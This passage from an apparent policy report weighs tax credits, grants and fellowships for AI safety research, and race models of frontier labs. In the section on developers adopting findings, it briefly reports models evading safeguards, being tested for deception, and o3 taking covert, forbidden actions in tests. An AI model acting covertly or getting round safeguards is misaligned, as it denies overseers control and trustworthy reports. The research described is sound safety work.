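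The IVO that reviews a lab's risk controls should not certify its research claims. Under the bill, an IVO recommends corrective actions, so if a lab carried out a recommended study and claimed a credit for it, the same IVO would be judging work it had asked for. A lab might also object less to a harsh report on its risk controls if the same IVO were generous about its tax claim, or threaten to contest one decision because it disliked the other. Using separate organisations would avoid these conflicts, but there may be too few qualified ones at first.

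The bill's immunity covers lawsuits over catastrophes, not false tax certificates, so Congress would need a separate penalty for false certificates. US law keeps tax returns confidential, so the IRS would need clear authority to share a claim with a verifier.

Verification would also take up research time, which would not appear in the budget. The people best able to judge whether an experiment is good safety research are the ones who could be doing it. If an expert spends three months a year on claims, the subsidy has to produce at least that much extra research to make up for the loss. This is a reason to leave most of the checking to accountants and ask experts only about doubtful projects.

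### One claim from filing to payment

Suppose a lab wants a 25% credit for research on whether its models hide their abilities during tests. In October 2028, before the work starts, it sends a science agency a short plan and a $36 million budget for 2029. A panel of outside researchers and agency staff reads the plan and rejects $6 million for routine training on human feedback, because the law excludes it. The panel approves the other $30 million, with $8 million for salaries and $22 million for computing.

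During 2029 the lab gives the project a number and attaches it to every computing job and timesheet as the work happens. These records are much harder to rearrange later than a summary written for the tax return.

In early 2030 the lab files its claim for the full $30 million and pays a fee into a central pool. The fee is fixed by the size of the claim, whatever the outcome. The Treasury draws a verifier at random from the licensed organisations with no ties to the lab, and the lab cannot ask for another unless it can show a conflict of interest.

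Accountants check the salaries and find them correct. For the computing, the verifier picks 200 dollars at random from the $22 million and traces each to the job it paid for. Fourteen of them, or 7%, paid for training the lab's next commercial model. The verifier removes 7% of the computing cost, which is $1.54 million, and certifies $28.46 million. The credit comes to about $7.1 million. With a sample of this size, the 7% estimate could be off by about 3.5 percentage points either way, which would change the credit by roughly $190,000.

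A second verifier then repeats a fifth of the sample, without knowing what the first one found. Repeating a small part of every claim would work better here than Gujarat's lottery over whole audits, because there are so few labs. If each lab had a 20% chance of a repeat check each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of going five years without one. If the two verifiers often disagree about the same jobs, the Treasury pays the first one less next time, and eventually stops using it.

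The verifier also confirms that the lab has published its findings and examines any redactions. It sends the certificate directly to the IRS. The IRS checks the arithmetic, confirms that the certificate is valid and that the lab has not claimed the same costs elsewhere, and sends the money or reduces the tax bill. The lab can appeal decisions about its research to the original panel.

If the verifiers cost $300,000, they take about 4% of the credit. In this example, the panel and the verifiers also cut $1.9 million from the $9 million credit that the lab's original budget would have earned. But for a company with $400,000 of eligible costs, the same procedure would cost three times its $100,000 credit. Small claims would need something closer to Norway's system, with approval of the plan, an ordinary accountant's signature and full checks of a few randomly chosen claims each year.

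The lab would get its money perhaps nine months after the end of the year in which it did the research. That delay would matter little to Google, but it could stop a start-up from doing the work. The government could pay small companies most of the credit when the panel approves the plan, and recover the money if the company never does the research. It would lose some of that money when companies failed before repaying it.

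## Do grants and fellowships change who works on what?

A verifier cannot tell whether a grantee would have done the promised research anyway. Money spent outside the companies could train people who would otherwise have stayed out of the field, persuade established scientists to change subject, or produce findings that companies use. Economists have studied all three effects in medicine and energy. Their best studies compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, much as the British tax study compared companies on either side of a size limit. There seems to be no such published comparison for AI safety.

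### The price of changing a scientist's subject

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly lets scientists propose their own topics, but also sets aside money for topics it chooses, typically $2 million to $3 million for something as narrow as childhood brain tumours. *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers 2019) compares applicants for this money whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

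Myers also estimated how much money it takes for scientists to change topics, based on how they weighed the money on offer against the topic's distance from their earlier work when deciding whether to apply. For a 30% change in their research, which is common in his data, scientists would need to expect roughly $4 million. None of the NIH's usual grants pays that much. Closeness to past work affected the decision to apply far more than money did. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile.

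The published version of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) concludes that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost.

The average Alignment Project grant is about £450,000, roughly a seventh of Myers's $4 million, so these grants will probably go mostly to people whose work is already close to alignment. But the NIH figures may overstate how much money it takes to get AI researchers to switch topics. A biologist who switches to a different disease may need new equipment and staff, whereas a machine learning researcher can study deception with the computers and code they already use. The economists who won Alignment Project grants kept their methods and changed only what they applied them to. The fading effect is more worrying, because many safety grants, including Canada's and AI Forge's, last only about a year.

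### What companies take from public research

Each NIH institute covers a disease or group of diseases. Committees of scientists score the applications, and the institute funds them in order until its money runs out. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, looked at the 25 applications on either side of that line. On average, about half of a research area's applications in this range should win, but by luck some areas had more above the line and received a windfall. A windfall in one year did not predict an area's funding in the years before or after, which suggests that it was luck.

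The researchers then counted company patents that drew on related scientific work. An extra $10 million for an area led to about 2.7 more patents, or one for every two or three grants. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from about zero to more than five. A comparison that used all the variation in funding gave 3.6. If public money had only replaced research that companies would have done anyway, the number of patents would not have risen.

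At least half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the money was meant for. This is a bonus in medicine but could be a problem in AI, because a grant for interpretability might help companies build more capable models as well as safer ones. Companies also patent only findings they expect to profit from, so the study is weak evidence that a developer would adopt a safety method that costs it money.

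Who funds research also affects how much of it companies can claim. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, the economist Sabrina Howell's NBER summary of her own research, reports that researchers affected by falls in federal funding at 22 US universities were about twice as likely to be named as inventors on a patent but published fewer papers, especially basic and highly cited ones. This was partly because private funders stepped in and kept the results for themselves. A company that wants to support open safety research therefore has to give up its claim on the findings.

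### Small awards to small companies

US agencies must spend part of their research budgets on small companies, through a programme called Small Business Innovation Research. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) covers more than 4,500 companies that applied to the Department of Energy's programme between 1995 and 2013. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, 11 on average, before they knew how many would win. Usually one or two won, and the study compares companies just above the cutoff with those just below it.

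A first award of up to $150,000 raised a company's later patents, weighted by citations, by about 250% from an average of 12. It also raised employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), estimated that an award raised a company's chance of getting venture capital from 10% to 19%.

Companies that won the first award could then compete for up to $1 million more. This second award doubled their weighted patents from an average of 20 but had no measurable effect on growth. These figures imply that the first award produced about 20 weighted patents per $100,000 and the second about two. The estimate for the second award may be too high, because too few companies competed for it to compare winners with near-winners. The first award had the largest effect on young companies, and each earlier award a company had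 won reduced the effect by 20%.

Howell could not link the patents to the funded projects, and the results describe companies near the cutoff, not the obvious winners. Within those limits, the results support small grants to new groups over large renewals for established ones. The evidence applies better to small companies that build monitoring tools than to safety non-profits, which rarely seek patents or venture capital.

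How narrowly a call for proposals defines its topic also affects the results. The Air Force ran ordinary competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, alongside open ones in which companies could propose anything they thought it needed. Howell and her co-authors found that winning an open competition made a company more likely to attract venture capital and to have the military adopt its technology, while winning an ordinary one had no measurable effect. A safety funder that defines its topics too narrowly may pay for work that nobody uses, but one that leaves them entirely open will again have to tell safety research from capability research.

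Money also seems to matter more than the honour of winning. Santoleri et al. studied a European grant scheme for small companies and found that those given only a "quality stamp", without funding, did not improve. This is some evidence against Arbel's hopes for medals, though a presidential award would attract far more attention.

### Winners and near-winners early in a career

Young researchers have less to give up when they change subject. Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared people who won NIH fellowships soon after finishing a doctorate with applicants who didn't. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. An ordinary NIH research grant, worth about $1.7 million, also led to about one extra publication, an increase of only 7%. The effect was probably this small because established scientists who lose one grant find another.

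In a 2018 paper, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied a Dutch grant programme for new researchers. Those who narrowly won a grant received more than twice as much research funding over the following eight years as those who narrowly lost. Better work in between did not explain the gap, but part of it arose because the losers applied for fewer grants afterwards. An award can therefore advance a researcher's career without improving their work, and a rejection can discourage good researchers from seeking more funding.

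Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang found in 2019 that young scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant were more likely to leave the system than those who narrowly won one, but that those who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. AI safety fellowships reject many applicants. MATS (2026) reports that about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 round of its fellowship and that it made about 120 offers.

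### Where AI safety fellows work

Published figures suggest that most alumni of AI safety fellowships go on to work in the field. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, a recruitment notice, reports that MATS has had 446 fellows so far and that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security. Christopher Clay, in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go*, reached a similar figure from the profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He counted only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and he used AI tools and his own judgement to decide who worked in safety.

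Results for small groups vary more. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* reports that 61% of one group were working full-time on AI safety within five months, while 17% had not found a job. Judging by these percentages, the group probably had about 18 people, so one person's outcome can change a percentage by more than five points.

Fellows' chances of joining a frontier lab depend heavily on who runs the programme. Anthropic hires more than a third of its own fellows. Most fellows in the 2024 MATS group were aiming for a frontier lab, but the organisers found no clear case of one who had planned to join a lab and did. Clay estimated that about 4.5% of the alumni in his data, or around 30 people, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. Some of them may be doing capability research.

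None of these figures has a comparison group, so none shows how many fellows would have ended up in the same jobs anyway. Evaluation specialist Laura Thomas-Walters checked 17 programmes for *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other control group. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes.

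Programmes that discuss what would have happened without them ask their fellows. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (2024) reports a survey in which 46% of alumni responded, and 78% of respondents said their publication would "possibly" or "probably" not have happened without MATS. "Possibly" is weak evidence, and people who did well are more likely to answer. In the same survey, 30% said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this motivated would often have entered the field anyway, and that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people rather than how much it changes them.

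Asked in a later survey, from 2025, what about the fellowship had made the difference, 32 respondents named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to MATS. Respondents could probably choose several answers. The last three answers suggest that much of the benefit comes from helping employers notice good candidates. This helps an employer with hundreds of applications to read, but it adds a researcher to the field only if the job would otherwise have gone to someone worse or stayed empty.

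Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get strong people into safety careers sooner, and that 10% of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months. He also said that Coefficient Giving had investigated MATS's impact in detail but never published the results. Another programme, ML4Good, responded to the criticism by publishing an impact assessment in 2026. The assessment gives costs and response rates but has no comparison group either. ML4Good hopes to follow up rejected applicants from its next cohort.

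### Whether developers use the findings

Nobody seems to have counted how often AI developers adopt the results of outside grants, so the evidence consists of individual cases. The clearest is probably AI control, the design of safeguards that should work even if a model tries to get around them. Redwood Research, a small non-profit, set out the idea in December 2023. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted models from the three leading labs up to July 2024. Google DeepMind made such safeguards part of its published safety plan in April 2025, and OpenAI now uses a good deal of computing power to monitor its systems.

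Marius Hobbhahn, the founder of Apollo Research, says the organisation would not exist without the MATS fellowship. Apollo tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had it test o1 before the model's release in 2024. In 2025 the two organisations jointly developed training that cut the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model took covert, forbidden actions in tests from 13% to 0.4%.

These cases show that outsiders can influence developers, at least when the work solves a problem the developer already has. But they are the successes that people remember. Companies would have needed a way to monitor AI agents once they were running thousands of them, so Redwood may have brought control research forward by a year or two without changing where the companies ended up. Measuring the share of all funded papers that developers cite or build on would be an inexpensive first step toward estimating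 this influence.

### What is in short supply

The value of another grant depends on what is holding safety research back, and people in the field disagree about that.

One argument that money is short is that the Alignment Project had vetted more proposals than it could fund until OpenAI contributed. Coefficient Giving, which has far more to spend, reports the opposite problem.

Those who think experienced people are scarce point to the number of beginners. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026, at least five times the 373 safety staff that Glass.ai found at four leading labs. Żurek concludes that the field lacks senior mentors, experienced managers and grantmakers, and Kidd reports that grantmakers are struggling to hire. Both know the field first-hand, but neither has shown that a shortage of mentors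 is the main limit on how much research gets done.

Computing is harder to judge. If Anthropic spent about $356 million on safety computing in the first half of 2026, and had only the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai counted, it spent about $500,000 a month per person. With three times as many staff, it would still have spent more than $160,000 a month on each. An Anthropic fellow gets about $15,000 a month. But much of that computing probably goes toward checking models before release, which outsiders do not have to do, and most fellows publish with what they have.

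Money cannot buy access to unreleased models, so if access is what limits research, extra grants will mostly produce more research on questions that people can study with public models.

A shortage of experienced supervisors seems the most plausible of these for now, because beginners are plentiful and several kinds of organisation report the shortage. It would also explain why funders and applicants disagree about money. Funders with plenty to give would still reject new researchers with sound ideas if few projects had someone experienced to lead them.

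### What a funder could randomise

Funders could settle much of this by running experiments. *Experimentation at NIH* (Myers 2023) criticizes the NIH for paying for some of the most important experiments in medicine without yet running experiments on its own funding. A safety funder could start by testing for the four possible shortages.

| Suspected shortage | What to assign by lottery | What to measure |
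|---|---|---|
| Money | grants among borderline proposals | how many of the losing projects go ahead anyway |
| Experienced people | pay for senior researchers who are willing to supervise | whether they take on more people, and what those people produce |
| Computing | extra credits among teams that already have grants | quality of the results, as judged by a panel that does not know who got the credits |
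| Access | supervised use of unreleased models | findings that the team could not have made on public models |

The last of these would need a developer's cooperation. The others need only the funder's own budget.

Fellowships may not need a lottery to start measuring their effects. For its summer 2026 round, MATS had about 100 mentors, many of whom ranked their own applicants, and it made offers to those at the top of each list. This resembles Howell's data, with many small competitions and one or two winners in each. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing the people just above the cutoff with those just below it, using the programmes' existing records and public information on where people now work. Programmes would need applicants' consent or another lawful basis for using their data. Some rejected applicants will also have joined another fellowship, as about a fifth of Clay's alumni did at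 some point, so the comparison would show what one fellowship adds beyond the alternatives, rather than its effect compared with no fellowship.

A lottery among borderline applicants would give a cleaner answer, and the strongest candidates could still be admitted as usual. For example, MATS could fill 80 places in the normal way and draw lots for another 40 among 80 borderline applicants. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers were working on AI safety 18 months later, three rounds would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the true rates were 60% and 50%, it would take about ten rounds, so several programmes would have to pool their results.

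Kidd objects that AI is advancing too fast to accept even slightly weaker fellows. That objection is less serious if selectors can't reliably tell borderline candidates apart, and there is some evidence that they can't. When a senior researcher looked back at early ratings of 60 junior safety researchers, the two who turned out strongest had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". If the comparison uses past rounds, it also doesn't require accepting any weaker fellows.

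A lottery among borderline applicants could not show whether a whole programme was worthwhile, because a few exceptional fellows may account for most of its value and the lottery would not include them. It would still help a funder decide whether to pay for another 40 places, since the exceptional applicants would get in anyway and the extra places would go to borderline ones.

Neither method shows whether a fellow who gets a job has displaced someone equally good. To find out, a funder could invite safety organisations to apply for funding for a research post, choose half of them by lottery to receive it, and compare how many researchers each group employs two years later. If the funded organisations had stopped advertising other jobs, the two groups would employ about the same number.

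## Would subsidised safety work make a race between companies safer?

Even if a credit or grant leads AI companies to do more safety research, the industry may end up little safer. A company that has made its next model safer can build it faster without taking on more risk, and rivals may speed up in response. The evidence on this comes mainly from economic models of companies racing to build a powerful and dangerous technology.

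### A two-company race

Imagine two companies, Alder and Birch, that divide their spending between speed (*x*) and safety (*y*). Alder's chance of winning the race, *q*, is its share of all spending on speed. If it wins, the chance that its system is safe, *s*, is the share of its own spending that went to safety:

$$q_A = \frac{x_A}{x_A + x_B}, \qquad s_A = \frac{y_A}{x_A + y_A}$$

A winner with a safe system earns $100 billion. If the system is unsafe, there is an accident, nobody gets the prize, and both companies lose $50 billion, whichever of them caused it. (Outsiders would lose too, but the companies ignore that.) Alder's expected profit, in billions of dollars, is

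$$u_A = 100\,q_A s_A - 50\,\bigl[q_A(1-s_A) + q_B(1-s_B)\bigr] - x_A - y_A$$

Birch's profit has the same form. Each company chooses the spending that earns it the most, given what the other spends. The table shows the spending they settle on under five policies.

| Policy | Speed spending, each | Safety spending, each | Chance of an accident | Cost to the Treasury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No subsidy | $4.7 billion | $14.1 billion | 25.0% | nothing |
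| 25% off all research | $6.3 billion | $18.8 billion | 25.0% | $12.5 billion |
| 25% credit on safety only | $5.6 billion | $18.0 billion | 23.6% | $9.0 billion |
| The same credit, with speed spending frozen | $4.7 billion | $17.0 billion | 21.7% | $8.5 billion |
| No subsidy, with speed spending cut in half | $2.3 billion | $10.9 billion | 17.7% | nothing |

The discount on all research, which resembles the existing US research credit, leads companies to do more of everything without making an accident less likely. The safety credit does make an accident less likely, but both companies also spend 19% more on speed, because a safer winner is more likely to keep the prize and so winning is worth more. The extra spending on speed cancels nearly three-fifths of the improvement the credit would have brought if speed spending had not changed.

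That fraction depends heavily on how effective safety spending is. The companies in the table spend three times as much on safety as on speed, which no real lab does. If safety spending were a hundred times as effective, each company would spend about 18 cents on safety for every dollar on speed, and the chance of an accident would be 5.2% without a subsidy. The credit would cut that chance to 4.5%, and extra speed would offset only about a tenth of the improvement.

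The safety gain can also disappear entirely. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* describes a model in which a breakthrough makes safety cheaper for everyone, and companies use all of the gain to build riskier, more capable systems. A company already building the most capable system it can is the exception, because it cannot turn extra safety into more performance. Small improvements may therefore help least at companies that are already fairly careful. The effect can occur even without competition. *Notes on risk compensation* works through a case in which a single lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe caused by AI, yet extra safety work lowers the chance of survival because it encourages the lab to build more capable systems.

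### Helping one company

In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) use a more general version of the Alder and Birch model to ask what happens when computing gets cheaper. The discount they model applies to all computing, whether it is used for speed or safety, so it is closer to a cloud provider's special price or the ordinary research credit than to a safety credit.

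When the companies are identical, the answer depends on how much harder safety gets as systems improve. In the Alder and Birch example, doubling both kinds of spending leaves the risk unchanged, so a general discount doesn't affect it. If safety gets harder more quickly than in this example, cheaper computing makes an accident more likely, and more expensive computing makes it less likely.

A modest discount on one company's computing often makes the race more dangerous. A large enough discount raises the chance of a safe outcome towards 100%, because rivals can no longer compete and the company can spend freely on safety. Offering such a discount would require a government to choose the winner of the race. The result also assumes that the company gains nothing from being further ahead. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer strictly holds if more capable systems are valuable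 in themselves.

Giving a discount to the more careful company can backfire when it is only slightly more careful than its rival. The rival cuts safety to catch up, and the careful company may not be able to make up for the added risk. If the reckless company gets the discount instead, it faces less pressure to rush, and the careful one cuts its own safety less to keep pace. Helping the careful company is usually better when its rival thinks safety is trivially easy. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of numbers, and did not prove that they hold in general.

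There is some evidence that companies would behave this way when behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a racing game were more likely to choose the unsafe option when they trailed their opponent, though they risked much less than a company does. However, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models rival states, finds that a laggard facing a moderately hostile leader uses a risky technology only if it catches up.

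A credit on safety alone is less likely to backfire than a discount on all computing. If only Alder gets the 25% credit, perhaps because Birch is in another country, the chance that Alder's system would cause an accident falls from 25% to 22.5%. Birch cuts its safety spending to $13.3 billion, and the chance for its system rises to 26%. The overall chance of an accident is 24.2%, so a credit for one company brings more than half the improvement of a credit for both. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a summary by one of the three researchers, similarly concludes that changing prices alone is not very promising and that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit is "probably much better".

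### How many companies race

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study a race in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. When more firms compete, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and existential risk rises.

The Alder and Birch example gives similar results. With no subsidy, a third company raises the chance of an accident from 25% to 31%, and a fourth raises it to 33%. Each company expects to gain $6.3 billion when there are two and to lose $7.7 billion when there are three. Even then, none of them wants to leave, because a company that dropped out while the others carried on would still expect to lose $15.4 billion from accidents and would have no chance at the prize.

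Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the point where this begins the critical market size. More resources per firm always bring artificial general intelligence sooner, but they reduce the risk when there are fewer firms than the critical size and increase it when there are more. UChicago Harris quotes Dziuda recommending both limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. A general subsidy to a crowded industry would be the worst case. Only about five American companies are large enough that they would need an independent verification organization under the FRONTIER Act, but whether five is above or below the critical size depends on gains and losses that nobody can yet estimate.

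They also find that a public AI project that puts safety ahead of speed can help in some circumstances, partly because private rivals then become more careful. The public project would presumably have to be competitive to influence them. The grants described earlier pay for research, and none is large enough to build such a project.

### Where the rush comes from

A subsidy for safety work does not change either of the two reasons for racing that Gan (2026) describes in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The first is that a faster lab has a better chance of commercial leadership, which Gan calls the contest. The second is that each lab counts only its own share of the catastrophe risk that its speed creates, which is a third when there are three labs.

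The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses top human experts in every field. Three racing labs take 18 months to get through it, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on capability research, chosen to maximise the labs' joint profits, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6%. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs, based on judgements in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also runs the model with a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

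Removing the contest alone cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all the risk it creates, while the contest continues, cuts it from 75% to 33%. These reductions add up to more than the whole gap between racing and the common limit because the two causes multiply each other, so the contest's share of that gap depends on which cause Gan removes first.

| | 75% chance of catastrophe when racing | 25% chance |
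|---|---|---|
| Contest's share, if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share, if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average | 65% | 44% |

The contest is probably a large part of the problem, but these shares are less informative than they look, because Gan sets the strength of the contest so that labs put half their computing into capability research. The contest therefore necessarily accounts for whatever the other motives don't explain. If it were half as strong, labs in the model would put 8% of their computing into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would be 49%.

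Gan also models raising every lab's safety share, as a successful credit would. When labs spend 5% of their computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe is 75%. At 10% it is 67.5%, and at 25% it is 53.6%. As the safety share rises, labs also raise capability research from 50% to 59% and then 75% of their computing, which leaves less for customers. A credit as effective as the Orphan Drug Act would raise a lab's safety share only from 5% to 8.4%. Making safety research more productive also leads labs to race faster, which cancels 26% to 34% of the gain.

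### Why the models disagree

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues assume that labs take computing for safety from the computing they use to develop AI faster, so a tax credit that moved more computing to safety would slow a lab down. In Gan's model, labs take it from the computing they use to serve customers, and they speed up. Arbel's case for a credit depends on the first assumption. Labs' own records could show which assumption is closer to the truth, and the study of 60 safety topics suggested earlier would collect those records.

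*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. Tsoy's supply-chain model has no prize for winning a race, which is one reason its conclusions about market incentives are more optimistic.

Whether a larger disaster deters companies also depends on the model. If the loss to each company in the Alder and Birch example rises from $50 billion to $100 billion, the chance of an accident falls from 25% to 20%, because each company can reduce the danger by spending more on safety. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two companies that choose only when to release a system. Both suffer the same disaster whoever causes it, so its size does not affect when they release. Tan's remedies are liability for the company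 responsible and an agreement to share the prize.

| Assumption | What it changes | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gets harder as models improve | whether cheaper computing raises the risk | computing needed to reach the same failure rate on successive models |
| A small lead is valuable | how hard companies race | how many customers switch after a rival's release, and for how long |
| Safety work reduces risk | what a credit or grant buys | trials for everyday failures, but nothing direct for catastrophes |
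| Safety work displaces capability work | whether a credit slows a lab | the lab's computing and staff records |
| Companies that fall behind cut safety | whether helping one company backfires | changes in testing time after a rival's release, if labs disclose it |

The effect of safety work on the risk of catastrophe is the hardest quantity to measure, and it affects every result. In Gan's model, if nothing were learned from safety research, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or under a common limit.

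### What this means for a credit, a grant and a requirement

A safety credit should reduce risk in most of these models, but by less than the rise in safety spending suggests. It should be available to all leading companies. They should not be able to claim it for general research by relabelling that research as safety work, because the general discount in the Alder and Birch example cost more than the safety credit and achieved nothing. Requiring labs to publish safety findings would not weaken the race. In Gan's model, labs slow down if they publish all their capability findings at once, because nobody can then get ahead, but no proposed credit would require that.

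A grant can achieve the same reduction in risk if it produces a method that companies adopt. If a free, published method made every dollar of safety spending a third more effective, Alder and Birch would settle at the same 23.6% chance of an accident as under the credit. The Treasury would save money if the grants that led to the method cost less than $9 billion. Every company can use the method, so none falls behind and feels pressure to cut corners. But the companies still race faster, and in this example they spend slightly less on safety.

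A requirement can limit speed directly. Halving speed spending brings the largest reduction in the two-company table. It also raises each company's expected profit from $6.3 billion to $19.1 billion, mostly because an accident is less likely and partly because both companies spend less. A rule that only sets a minimum safety share is weaker, as Gan's 25% case shows. In September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and outside audits. Gan points out that the accord doesn't limit speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race.

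Such a limit has to bind every company. If just one of Gan's three labs follows it, the other two cut capability research only from 50% of their computing to 35%, and the industry gets 27% of the risk reduction it would get if all three did.

Companies also need to be able to check whether their rivals have stopped racing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that would each stop if the other did, once the risk is high enough. If each learns only slowly that the other has stopped, they may race until disaster. Fast detection solves this problem, though it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first. Independent verification of how much computing goes into capability research would therefore be valuable even if no subsidy depended on it.

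The main argument against limiting how fast companies develop AI is that the risk might be low. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares penalties for unsafe developers with rewards for safe ones, using a model. If ignoring safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, companies in the model choose safety without any incentive when the chance of disaster is above 78%. Between 33% and 78%, they race although all would do better to be safe, and penalties usually work better than rewards. Below 33%, moving fast is better for the companies as a group, and strong penalties hold back useful work while rewards do not.

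Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice while the risk is unknown. This is the best support for a tax credit in this literature. But a disaster in their model harms only the company that took the risk, so their 33% threshold is far too high for an accident that would also harm the public. The rewards in their model also come from other careful companies, which slow themselves down to speed up a safe rival. A tax credit would speed up a safe lab only if the lab spent the money on going faster.
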